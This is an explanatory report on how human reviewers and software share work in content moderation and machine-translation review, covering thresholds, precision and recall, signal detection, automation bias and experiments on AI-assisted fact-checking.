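# Human-AI teaming in content moderation and translation review

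## How reviewers and software divide the work

Content moderation means deciding whether posts on a website or app break its rules. Translation review means checking and correcting a translation, which is now often drafted by a machine, before readers rely on it. In both jobs, software scores posts or sentences, flags some as doubtful, sometimes proposes a decision, and on large platforms often makes the decision itself. The reviewer is the person who makes or corrects the decision, and may be a moderator, a fact-checker, a translator, or a reviser who checks a translator's work.

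Software has to pick out what people read because there is too much for them to read all of it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. The European Commission's machine translation service delivered 890 million pages in 2025, while its translation department produces a little over 2 million a year. Much of the research asks whether a tool can point reviewers to likely errors without also determining what they conclude, and whether a person and a tool together get more right than the better of the two alone, which researchers call complementarity.

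### A post, from upload to appeal

When someone in the United States uploads a video to TikTok, automated systems check its images, audio, title, description and keywords before anyone else can watch it, according to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). If the systems find nothing, the video goes up. If they find a possible violation, they either remove the video automatically, which TikTok reserves for clear-cut matters such as nudity, or send it to a moderator. Software helps the moderator by marking objects in single frames that may break the rules and, for suspected misinformation, by extracting the video's claims so that the moderator can check them directly. The moderator then removes the video or lets it go up. A video that passes can be reviewed again if a user reports it or if the system sends it back because it has become very popular.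 If the uploader disputes a removal, moderators handle the appeal.

Automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content on TikTok without human review in the second half of 2025, according to the company's own figures, quoted by Social Media Today.

A classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labelled, gives each post a score for some kind of violation. The platform sets a threshold, and the software flags or acts on posts that score above it. A flag only marks an item as probably needing attention. One rule can have several thresholds. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) explains that platforms have used hate speech classifiers that send a post to a person at a lower score and remove it only at a very high one. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote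 it or pass it to people (Meta, 2022). Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes how reviewers each work through a queue and can hand hard cases on to specialists.

Outsiders can rarely check how a platform divides moderation between people and software. Bluesky, a smaller network, is an exception because it publishes every label that its moderation service applies. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.6 million labels on posts from 2025 and measured how long after posting each one appeared. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". Delay is only a rough indicator of human involvement, since a post can also wait a week because nobody reported it, but Bluesky confirms in its transparency report that people apply the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels.

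Appeals are the last step. According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal channels, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. People appeal decisions they think are wrong, so this rate is a poor guide to how many of the other decisions were wrong. Meta is moving enforcement towards newer AI systems, but humans still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026).

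### A text, from machine output to revision

In the traditional translation workflow, a person reads every sentence. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) reproduced the whole workflow in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, using 99 passages of English news, legal, audit and technical text. Thirteen machine systems translated the passages into Czech. Fifteen professionals then corrected the machine translations, a step called post-editing, and 17 other professionals revised the result. The revisers had instructions to fix only true errors and ignore their own preferences. This instruction is sensible but hard to enforce, which complicates any study that counts a reviser's changes as errors.

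*LangMark* (2025) also reproduces instructions for post-editors, which require them to compare the source with the machine's suggestion, reuse the good parts and run the usual checks on spelling and punctuation. They must take special care with terminology, since a general-purpose system may not use the client's terms. The amount of editing depends on the contract. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* describes a tender from the EU's Translation Centre that distinguishes light post-editing, which leaves style alone, from full post-editing. Contractors must verify every segment in either case. The European Commission's own translators may use or ignore machine output, and in-house staff check outside contractors' work.

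Quality estimation software assesses a machine translation before the post-editor works on it. It predicts how good the translation is, or where it is wrong, without a correct version for comparison. In *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, Liu, Dai and Li (2025) studied YiCAT, a Chinese translation platform where the translator can display a grade of A, B or C beside each sentence. An A means the sentence needs little editing, and a C means it needs heavy editing or a fresh translation.

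The same kind of score can also work as a gate that sends sentences above a threshold straight to the reader, and Smartling sells a product that does this. *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow* (Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues, 2021) estimated the effect of different thresholds on texts from a European public administration. Professionals post-edited every sentence, and others rated the versions before and after editing as acceptable or not. For Dutch web text meant for publication, a threshold of 0.90 would have sent 24% of sentences to a post-editor, and 94.7% of all final sentences would have been acceptable, against 97.9% when people edited everything. For consumers' complaints, which staff only needed to understand, the same threshold would have sent more than half of the sentences to a post-editor, but only 83.9% of all final sentences would have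 been acceptable, against 97.7% with full editing. The machine had translated the complaints much less well, and raters accepted 54% of its unedited sentences, compared with 91% for the web text. The web sample was only about a hundred sentences and the models are old, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the results show that a threshold that looks safe for one kind of text may not be safe for another from the same office.

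Newer models also miss some errors. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) examined COMETKiwi, a widely used quality estimation model, on the manuals, interface labels and similar material that commercial translators handle. The model gave the same score to a French sentence with and without the special space that belongs before an exclamation mark, because its input processing drops that character. When an English sentence contained a blank for the reader to fill in, the model scored a German translation that wrongly filled the blank at 84.2 and the correct one at 78.9. It also did not consistently catch wrong digits in long numbers. Human translators often spot these mistakes easily.

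### What the software leaves to the person

All of these arrangements fit on one scale, according to how much of the decision is still open when an item reaches a reviewer.

In the simplest arrangement, the software only ranks the queue. Meta (2024) orders posts for human review by severity, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. The reviewer then judges each post unaided. When there are more posts than reviewers can get through, the lowest-ranked ones go unreviewed, so the ranking settles those cases by default.

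A flag on an item, such as YiCAT's C, goes a little further by showing the reviewer where to slow down, but it does not show what is wrong or whether anything is. Error highlights narrow the search to particular words. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied them with 42 professional post-editors. TikTok's marks on video frames do a similar job for moderators. The reviewer must judge whether each marked spot is a fault and repair it if so. They must also keep reading the unmarked words, the duty most at risk from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a tool's output or to miss what it does not flag.

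Some software suggests a verdict before the reviewer judges the post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models that pick out the relevant clauses of a platform's policy for the moderator and, in hard cases, supply reasons. The reviewer formally keeps the whole decision, but the job has changed from judging a post to agreeing or disagreeing with a judgement. The order can also be reversed. Kayyali notes that Meta has begun to use language models for a second opinion before it acts on some posts.

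In the most automated arrangement, the software decides the clear cases itself and passes only the uncertain ones to people. It usually removes posts with a violation score above an upper threshold, leaves up those below a lower threshold, and sends the rest to reviewers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version, in which a language model can answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A second model, trained to predict the first one's mistakes, then selects the answers that a person should review.

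Lykouris and Weng argue that the choice of posts for human review should depend on how much loss a reviewer could avoid, rather than on how close the posts are to the borderline. Let *c* be the harm in a post, positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign and removing it would be a loss. Leaving up all posts of one type causes an average loss of E[max(*c*, 0)] per post, and removing them all causes an average loss of E[max(−*c*, 0)]. Software acting alone takes the option with the smaller loss, so that loss is what human review could avoid. Suppose that every post of one type has *c* = 0.1. The type is almost on the borderline, but the software loses nothing by removing all of it. In another type, seven posts in ten have *c* = 5 and three in ten have *c* = −5. The average is 2, far from the borderline, but removing every post loses 1.5 per post, which a reviewer could avoid.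 Their rule sends a post to a reviewer when the avoidable loss over the post's lifetime outweighs the congestion from similar posts already waiting.

The model makes the strong assumption that reviewers see the true harm in a post. It more realistically assumes that no person ever looks at the posts the software handles without sending them to a reviewer, and that the software learns nothing from those posts.

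In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), moderators write rules in advance that define where they trust a model, such as on comments containing a certain word. The model acts only on the cases those rules cover, and moderators don't decide each of them individually.

### Counting errors in a queue of 10,000 posts

Whether this works depends on error rates, which are easy to misread. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive, 200 of them break the rules, and a tool flags 90% of the violations and 5% of the acceptable posts.

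| | Breaks the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the tool catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags, 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 180 of 670, or 27%. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the tool classifies correctly, here 94.9%. When violations are rare, accuracy alone is close to useless, because a tool that flagged nothing would score 98% on these posts.

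Precision and the false positive rate both concern wrongly flagged posts, but they are different quantities, and even specialists confuse them. Lai and colleagues report that moderators of a Reddit forum asked them to shut down a classifier they were trying out there because of "high false positive rates (i.e., low precision)". Nearly three in four flags from the tool in the table are wrong, which is what a moderator working through them would notice, even though its false positive rate is only 5%. Precision also depends on the share of posts in the queue that break the rules. If 2,000 of the 10,000 posts broke the rules, the same tool would flag 1,800 of them and 400 acceptable posts, and its precision would be 82%. For nine in ten of its flags to be right at the original 2%, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%.

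Two per cent is a realistic share of harmful posts. When Singh and colleagues read 1,000 random Bluesky posts, they judged 27 harmful. The moderation service had labelled 6 of those, a recall of 22%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. Measuring recall takes a lot of work because someone has to read many harmless posts to find the harmful ones the service missed. In a separate search, the team found 36 harmful image posts that the service had missed, 22 of which had scored just below a threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more wrong flags.

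To measure precision, the readers checked 1,000 posts that already carried labels and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. The sample had equal numbers of posts for each of nine labels. Weighted by how often Bluesky applies each label, agreement would be roughly 95%, because "porn" dominates and the readers agreed with every "porn" label they checked. They agreed with only 51% of "rude" labels, but nearly all of those posts were replies, and the readers saw them without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have seen. Every error rate depends on a reference judgement, the decision that counts as correct, and here the moderators may sometimes have been better placed to make it than the readers.

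### Three things called bias

Bias concerns how errors are distributed, which an error rate doesn't show because it is an average. People use the word "bias" for faults in three different places.

One source of bias is the reviewer. A moderator who deletes a newcomer's sarcastic comment but leaves up the same comment from a long-standing member is biased, whether or not software played a part.

The tool can also make more errors on some groups' posts than on others'. Suppose a classifier gives harmless posts in one dialect higher toxicity scores than harmless posts in another. In the queue above, 1,000 of the acceptable posts might be in that dialect and receive 150 of the 490 wrong flags, a false positive rate of 15%. The rate for everyone else would be 3.9%, and the overall rate would still be 5%. Context is a common source of these errors. Meta tells reviewers that a racial slur can be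 hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another, and the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that systems that handle language and context poorly remove too much as well as too little.

The third place bias can appear is the content itself. A translation from a language that doesn't specify gender might make every engineer a man. Each sentence may be defensible on its own, so even an unprejudiced post-editor who works sentence by sentence can approve them all.

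These faults can reinforce each other. Meta trains its software on its reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers are harsher on newcomers, the software may learn to be harsher on them too.

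## When a flag should help, in theory

A reviewer with an accurate tool can still make worse decisions than the tool would make alone. The result depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, counting the absence of a flag as a verdict of "acceptable". Let *c* be how often the reviewer, having seen the tool's verdict, decides correctly when the tool is right. Let *r* be how often the reviewer decides correctly when the tool is wrong. Then:

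team accuracy = *a* · *c* + (1 − *a*) · *r*

The first term represents good advice the reviewer followed, and the second represents bad advice the reviewer overrode. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the same sum.

In this example, a reviewer who gets 80% of posts right alone and a tool that gets 85% right judge the same 10,000 posts. The first row of the table assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the tool's.

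| | Right, of the 8,500 posts the tool gets right | Right, of the 1,500 it gets wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 6,800 | 1,200 | 80% |
| Tool alone | 8,500 | 0 | 85% |
| Together, *c* = 93%, *r* = 45% | 7,905 | 675 | 85.8% |
| Together, *c* = 93%, *r* = 30% | 7,905 | 450 | 83.6% |

Both teams beat the reviewer working alone, so a study that compared only aided and unaided reviewers would count both as successes. Only the team with *r* at 45% achieves complementarity. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies, people did better with AI help because the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could have improved just by always following it.

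The team beats the tool when it corrects more errors than it introduces by rejecting good advice, that is, when (1 − *a*) · *r* is greater than *a* · (1 − *c*). With these figures, *r* has to exceed 39.7%. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their task was different, but a reviewer who overrode this tool's wrong advice at similar rates would be about as accurate as the tool alone.

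The test is harder to pass when the tool is more accurate. If the tool is right 95% of the time and *c* stays at 93%, the reviewer loses 6.65 percentage points of accuracy by overriding correct advice. Catching every one of the tool's errors would recover at most 5 points, so the results would still be worse than the tool's alone.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad never beats the tool on average. A reviewer who followed the 85% tool in a random 93% of cases would be right 80.1% of the time. They also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a reviewer uses advice. In one hypothetical example, a tool is right 70% of the time, and two changes to the interface each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first change, people follow less advice, but all the advice they follow is correct. With the second,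 they follow nearly all the advice, but every override is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise distinguishes two losses relative to a perfectly rational decision-maker, one from following a tool too much or too little and the other from failing to tell cases apart.

In translation, *r* also depends on the reviewer's skill at the task. A moderator who rejects a wrong "violation" verdict has reached the right decision, but a post-editor who rejects a wrong word still has to find the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) illustrates this with two imaginary people who differ in how well they sort images into 1,000 categories. Both always know whether the AI is right, and they sort the image themselves when it isn't. With the AI's help, one scores 82% and the other 55%.

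### Errors that differ

The reviewer can only correct the tool on posts that the tool gets wrong and the reviewer can get right. Suppose the reviewer, who is 80% accurate when working alone, would fail on all 1,500 posts that the tool gets wrong, plus 500 others. Then even someone who always chose the better of the two answers would reach only 85%, the same as the tool. If the tool's and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated, both fail on only 300 posts, and always choosing the better answer could reach 97%.

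Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this overlap by having people and image-recognition networks classify 4,800 images with varying amounts of visual noise. The estimated correlation between a person's and a machine's judgements was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Combining a person with a machine therefore often gave better results than combining two people or two machines, although a person paired with one weak older network did not always beat two people. These gains from different errors came from a statistical model that combined each side's answer and stated confidence. A person who has just seen the machine's answer may not achieve the same gains.

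The advantage may also shrink. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* argues that as AI learns from more of the information people use, its predictions will become more accurate and more like people's, so people will add little on typical cases. They may still add a lot where past data doesn't help, which in moderation could include an insult coined last week.

Even when the human and the AI make different errors, their confidence isn't enough to determine which one to believe. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, assume that each party gives calibrated probabilities, meaning that 60% of the posts it rates 60% likely to break the rules do break them. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a decision will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always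 defer to the same party.

Suppose a reviewer and a tool each rate 200 posts, giving 100 of them a 60% chance of breaking the rules and the other 100 a 10% chance. Both rate the same 90 posts at 60%, of which 50 break the rules, and another 90 at 10%, of which none do. They disagree about the remaining 20, all of which break the rules. Both are calibrated, and either alone would get 150 posts right, or 75%. If the more confident party decides each post, all 20 disputed posts stay up, because 10% is further from 50% than 60% is, and accuracy falls to 70%. If a post comes down whenever either party rates it at 60%, accuracy rises to 80%. No one can tell from the ratings alone which rule is better, so someone has to check a sample of the disagreements against a reference judgement.

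Peng and colleagues allow one safe form of teamwork, in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only when certain. A post-editor who sees that the machine has changed a digit in a serial number has that certainty.

### Stricter or more discerning

A reviewer can catch more violations by getting better at recognising them or by removing more posts. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each post gives the reviewer some evidence of a violation, that violations give more of it on average, and that the reviewer removes every post whose evidence exceeds a cut-off. On a graph of this evidence, acceptable posts and violations form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres.

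*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which assume that both curves have the same spread. The hit rate *H* is the reviewer's own recall, and the false alarm rate *F* is the reviewer's own false positive rate. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ · [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

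A positive criterion means the reviewer is reluctant to call something a violation, and a negative one means the reviewer does so readily. Suppose a platform introduces flags, and the reviewer's hit rate rises from 70% to 85% while the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 22%.

| | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without flags | 70% | 10% | 0.524 | −1.282 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
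| With flags | 85% | 22% | 1.036 | −0.772 | 1.81 | −0.13 |

The reviewer has become stricter and no more discerning. A decision to be tougher would have had the same effect, without any software.

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how common violations are. In a test where half the posts break the rules, accuracy rises from 80% to 81.5%. In a queue of 10,000 posts with 200 violations, like the one in the previous section, the same reviewer would catch 30 more violations but wrongly remove 1,176 more acceptable posts, and accuracy would fall from 89.6% to 78.1%. Many experiments use a far higher share of violations than real queues contain, so their accuracy figures may not carry over to real queues.

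Being stricter about flagged posts can still be right. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best cut-off depends on how common violations are and how good or bad each outcome is. If both kinds of error are equally bad and 2% of posts break the rules, there are 49 acceptable posts for each violation. The reviewer should then remove a post only if its content is at least 49 times as likely to come from a violation as from an acceptable post. The tool in the previous section flagged 180 violations and 490 acceptable posts, so the required ratio drops to 2.7 for a flagged post and rises to about 466 for an unflagged one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) likewise finds that a person aided by an alert does best with two cut-offs, a lower one when the alert sounds and a higher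 one when it doesn't.

This reasoning treats the flag as separate evidence. If the same slur triggered the classifier and made the reviewer suspicious, a reviewer who counts the flag as new evidence counts the slur twice. This error is easy to make because a plain flag doesn't show what triggered it.

A flag that carries separate information should raise the d′ of the pair, because a reviewer who uses it well removes more of the flagged posts and fewer of the others. A flag can also help by directing attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, notes that people can use a cue only if it is available in time and they are able to notice it. If a flag marks one frame of a long video, or one wrong number in a long contract, the reviewer could easily see a violation or error they would otherwise have missed.

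Reasons attached to a suggested verdict could mislead a checker in two ways, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes for language models that check recommendations. A convincing chain of reasoning might make errors harder to spot, which would lower d′. Or a long chain might make the checker more doubtful, so that it rejects more sound recommendations while d′ stays the same.

### Automation bias

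Automation bias lowers *r*. It leads to what psychologists call commission errors, as when a moderator removes a harmless post because the tool flagged it as hate speech, and omission errors, as when a post-editor misses a mistranslation because no highlight marked it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students worked through simulated flights on a computer, keeping a marker on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also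 followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

These results fit the formula. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events. Students using it got 83.03 of those 88 right (*c* = 94%) and 5.64 of the other 12 (*r* = 47%), which adds up to the overall score of 88.67 that Skitka reports. Students without the aid scored 83.68, and someone who always obeyed it would have scored 88. So the aid helped despite automation bias, but students using it scored only 0.67 more than the aid would have alone. Even that lead is doubtful, because any reaction to an unannounced event counted as noticing it.

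The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so too much faith in it doesn't explain the misses. Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may not look at the other evidence, or they may look but give it less weight than the computer's advice. Putting the evidence next to the verdict would help people who don't look, but not people who look and discount it.

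Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to workload, saying it occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention and they neglect the automated one. This would fit a moderator with a long queue or a post-editor with a deadline. Alberdi (2009), writing about computer alerts in health care and other settings, warns that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests an attitude that training could correct, when some of the causes lie elsewhere. The word is still useful for describing a pattern in the data, as long as readers don't treat it as an explanation.

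The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes both forms of the bias and concludes that it persists with newer AI tools. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task similar to review work. Participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In post-editing, accepting a sentence usually takes less effort than repairing it.

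### Rare violations and frequent false alarms

Rare violations make both kinds of error more tempting. In the queue of 10,000 posts, a reviewer would have to read about 467 unflagged posts to find one violation. Skimming them is reasonable when time is limited, but it leads to omission errors.

Reviewers who have learned from experience that most flags are wrong may start to dismiss them all, including the correct ones, which lowers *c*. Those who don't yet know this may trust flags too much, assuming that a tool that "catches 90% of violations" is right in 90% of its flags. Psychologists call this error base rate neglect, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how it interacts with AI advice when one outcome is much more common than the other.

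If the software sends reviewers only the posts it flags, the reviewers can correct its 490 false alarms but none of its 20 misses. Suppose the reviewer with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate checks the 670 flagged posts, and these are no harder to judge than other posts, though they probably are. The reviewer removes 126 violations and 49 acceptable posts. Precision rises from 27% to 72%, but recall falls from 90% to 63% because the reviewer clears 54 violations that the software had caught.

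### Measuring displaced judgement

The worry that a tool displaces the reviewer's judgement covers several problems, of which researchers measure over-reliance most directly. They usually have the reviewer decide, see the tool's verdict, and then decide again. Only cases where the first decision differs from the verdict are informative, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the tool.

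| First decision | Tool | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correctly kept own decision |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correctly followed the tool |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a looser definition of over-reliance, which counts any wrong final decision that matches wrong advice, even if the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone. This can give a much higher rate. In the team with *r* at 45%, the reviewer ends up wrong on 825 of the 1,500 posts that the tool gets wrong, which is 55% over-reliance under the looser definition. If the reviewer alone would have got 1,200 of those posts right and 300 wrong, and the tool's advice corrected none of the 300, then the tool misled the reviewer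 on 525 of the 1,200, which is 44% under the stricter definition.

Schoeffer and colleagues object to having people decide twice, because people may cling to their first answer and because many real decisions involve no first answer. The evidence is also poorly suited to this purpose, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

Researchers can separate the effect of a flag from the effect of the content by showing reviewers the same post and randomly choosing which reviewers see a flag. Because the content is identical, any difference in removal rates is the effect of the flag. Wikipedia allows a similar comparison outside the laboratory, because edits that score just above the threshold for flagging are nearly the same as edits that score just below it.

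A difference alone does not prove that flags have displaced reviewers' judgement, because a sensible reviewer should respond to an informative flag. The response is a problem only if it is too large. The tool in the example flags 90% of violations and 5% of acceptable posts, so a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 18. A reviewer who treats the flag as near proof gives it too much weight. A simpler check is to look at wrong flags. If they make reviewers remove many more acceptable posts that the same reviewers would judge correctly without flags, the flags are replacing the reviewers' own judgement.

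Following a better tool isn't in itself a fault. The 80% reviewer who always follows the 85% tool gains five points of accuracy, more than the team with *r* at 30% gains. By the definition above, this reviewer's over-reliance is 100%, but someone who can't tell when the tool is wrong has no more accurate strategy. *In Search of Verifiability* recommends either judging the reviewer's strategy instead of whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, or simply measuring the team's performance. However, a reviewer who always follows the tool adds nothing to its accuracy, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should then be involved at all, unless for ethical or legal reasons.

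Independent reasons do exist in moderation and translation, so losing them matters even when accuracy holds up. An appeal is a weak safeguard if the second reviewer sees the same flag and reasons from it in the same way. Measuring the loss of independent reasons is possible, though harder than measuring over-reliance. Some reviewers could state which rule a post breaks, or what is wrong with a sentence, before they see the tool's reasons. Researchers could then compare these statements with ones that other reviewers write after seeing the tool's reasons. They could also check whether reviewers' mistakes become more like the tool's, and more like one another's, once everyone uses the tool.

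Regular tests without the tool would show whether reviewers can still do the job alone. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

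## Experiments on checking claims and moderating posts

On average, people with AI help do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the analysis expresses differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64, a fairly large effect, and worse than the better of people or AI alone by an average of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

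The loss came from decision tasks, in which people choose between fixed options, as a moderator does. The combination fell short by 0.27 in these tasks but was 0.19 ahead in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. That gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Post-editing involves both deciding and creating, since the translator judges a sentence and may then rewrite it, so neither average applies to it directly.

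In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and then a person decided the same question. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that this duplication is part of the problem, and that it would be better to give the AI only the parts of the task it does best. Just three of the experiments had divided a task this way in advance, which is too few to show whether it helps.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment they cite, by Cabrera and others, used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow its answers every time. People identifying birds scored 81%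 alone and 90% with the AI. Someone who knows birds can recognise many of the AI's mistakes, and *r* in the formula for team accuracy measures this ability.

Most of the AI in these experiments was older than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, but newer experiments don't suggest that this was the start of an improvement. In October 2026 the same team published a second synthesis, covering 420 papers on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain than the first. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces the second figure to 0.20.

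AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new synthesis. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked 30 more and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Human-AI combinations did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the suspicion about duplicated decisions. Several fact-checking experiments have tested how to divide the work and what to show the people who receive the hard cases.

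### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, said that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The 1,918 sentences came from the chatbot's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the reference judgement for each sentence. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and didn't select them for skill at fact-checking.

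The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to work in steps. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence.

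The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual participants on 75.1%. The paper gives two figures for a majority vote among participants, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, both below the model's. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, the model scored only 60.5%, while the participants' majority vote scored 71.3%. Using the participants' answers for those 280 and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

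That is complementarity, but the gain is about 30 more correct sentences out of 1,918. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. The threshold therefore partly fits the quirks of that sample, and the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller.

Since people were better than the model on these 280 sentences, the obvious next step was to help them with it. The researchers divided a new round of participants into ten groups of about 72 people each:

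- One group worked unaided.
- Another saw the model's searches and the results.
- A third also saw the quotations that the model had selected as evidence.
- Six groups saw various combinations of the model's reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
- The last saw a "debate", consisting of two full outputs from the model, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

All the aided groups read warnings that the material could be misleading. Only the group with search results and quotations was significantly more accurate than the unaided group. The table compares that group with one that also saw the reasoning and verdicts.

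| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper plots the 45% without stating it, but it can be calculated from the other two figures in the row and the model's accuracy. Reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy by about 15 points where the model was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. The model was wrong on two sentences in five, so the overall benefit was much smaller than it would have been if the model were nearly always right.

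When the model was wrong, participants who saw its verdict and a confidence score, but not its reasoning, also did significantly worse than unaided participants. Those who saw only the verdict did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Search results alone and the debate did not measurably mislead participants, but they didn't help either. Overall accuracy was 68.7% with search results and 64.9% with the debate, neither significantly different from working unaided. Participants may have ignored this material. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate as a method.

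Quotations may work because they save people from searching for evidence but let them draw their own conclusions. They can also be useful when the model's verdict is wrong, since it may find the right source but misinterpret it. TikTok does something similar in moderation by extracting a video's claims for the moderator to check. The result gives a platform some reason to show only the quotations or claims in hard cases and leave out the software's opinion.

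To test whether carelessness explained the harm, the researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among unaided participants, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the model got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so it made people try harder or check better. Participants who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided participants offered the same bonus.

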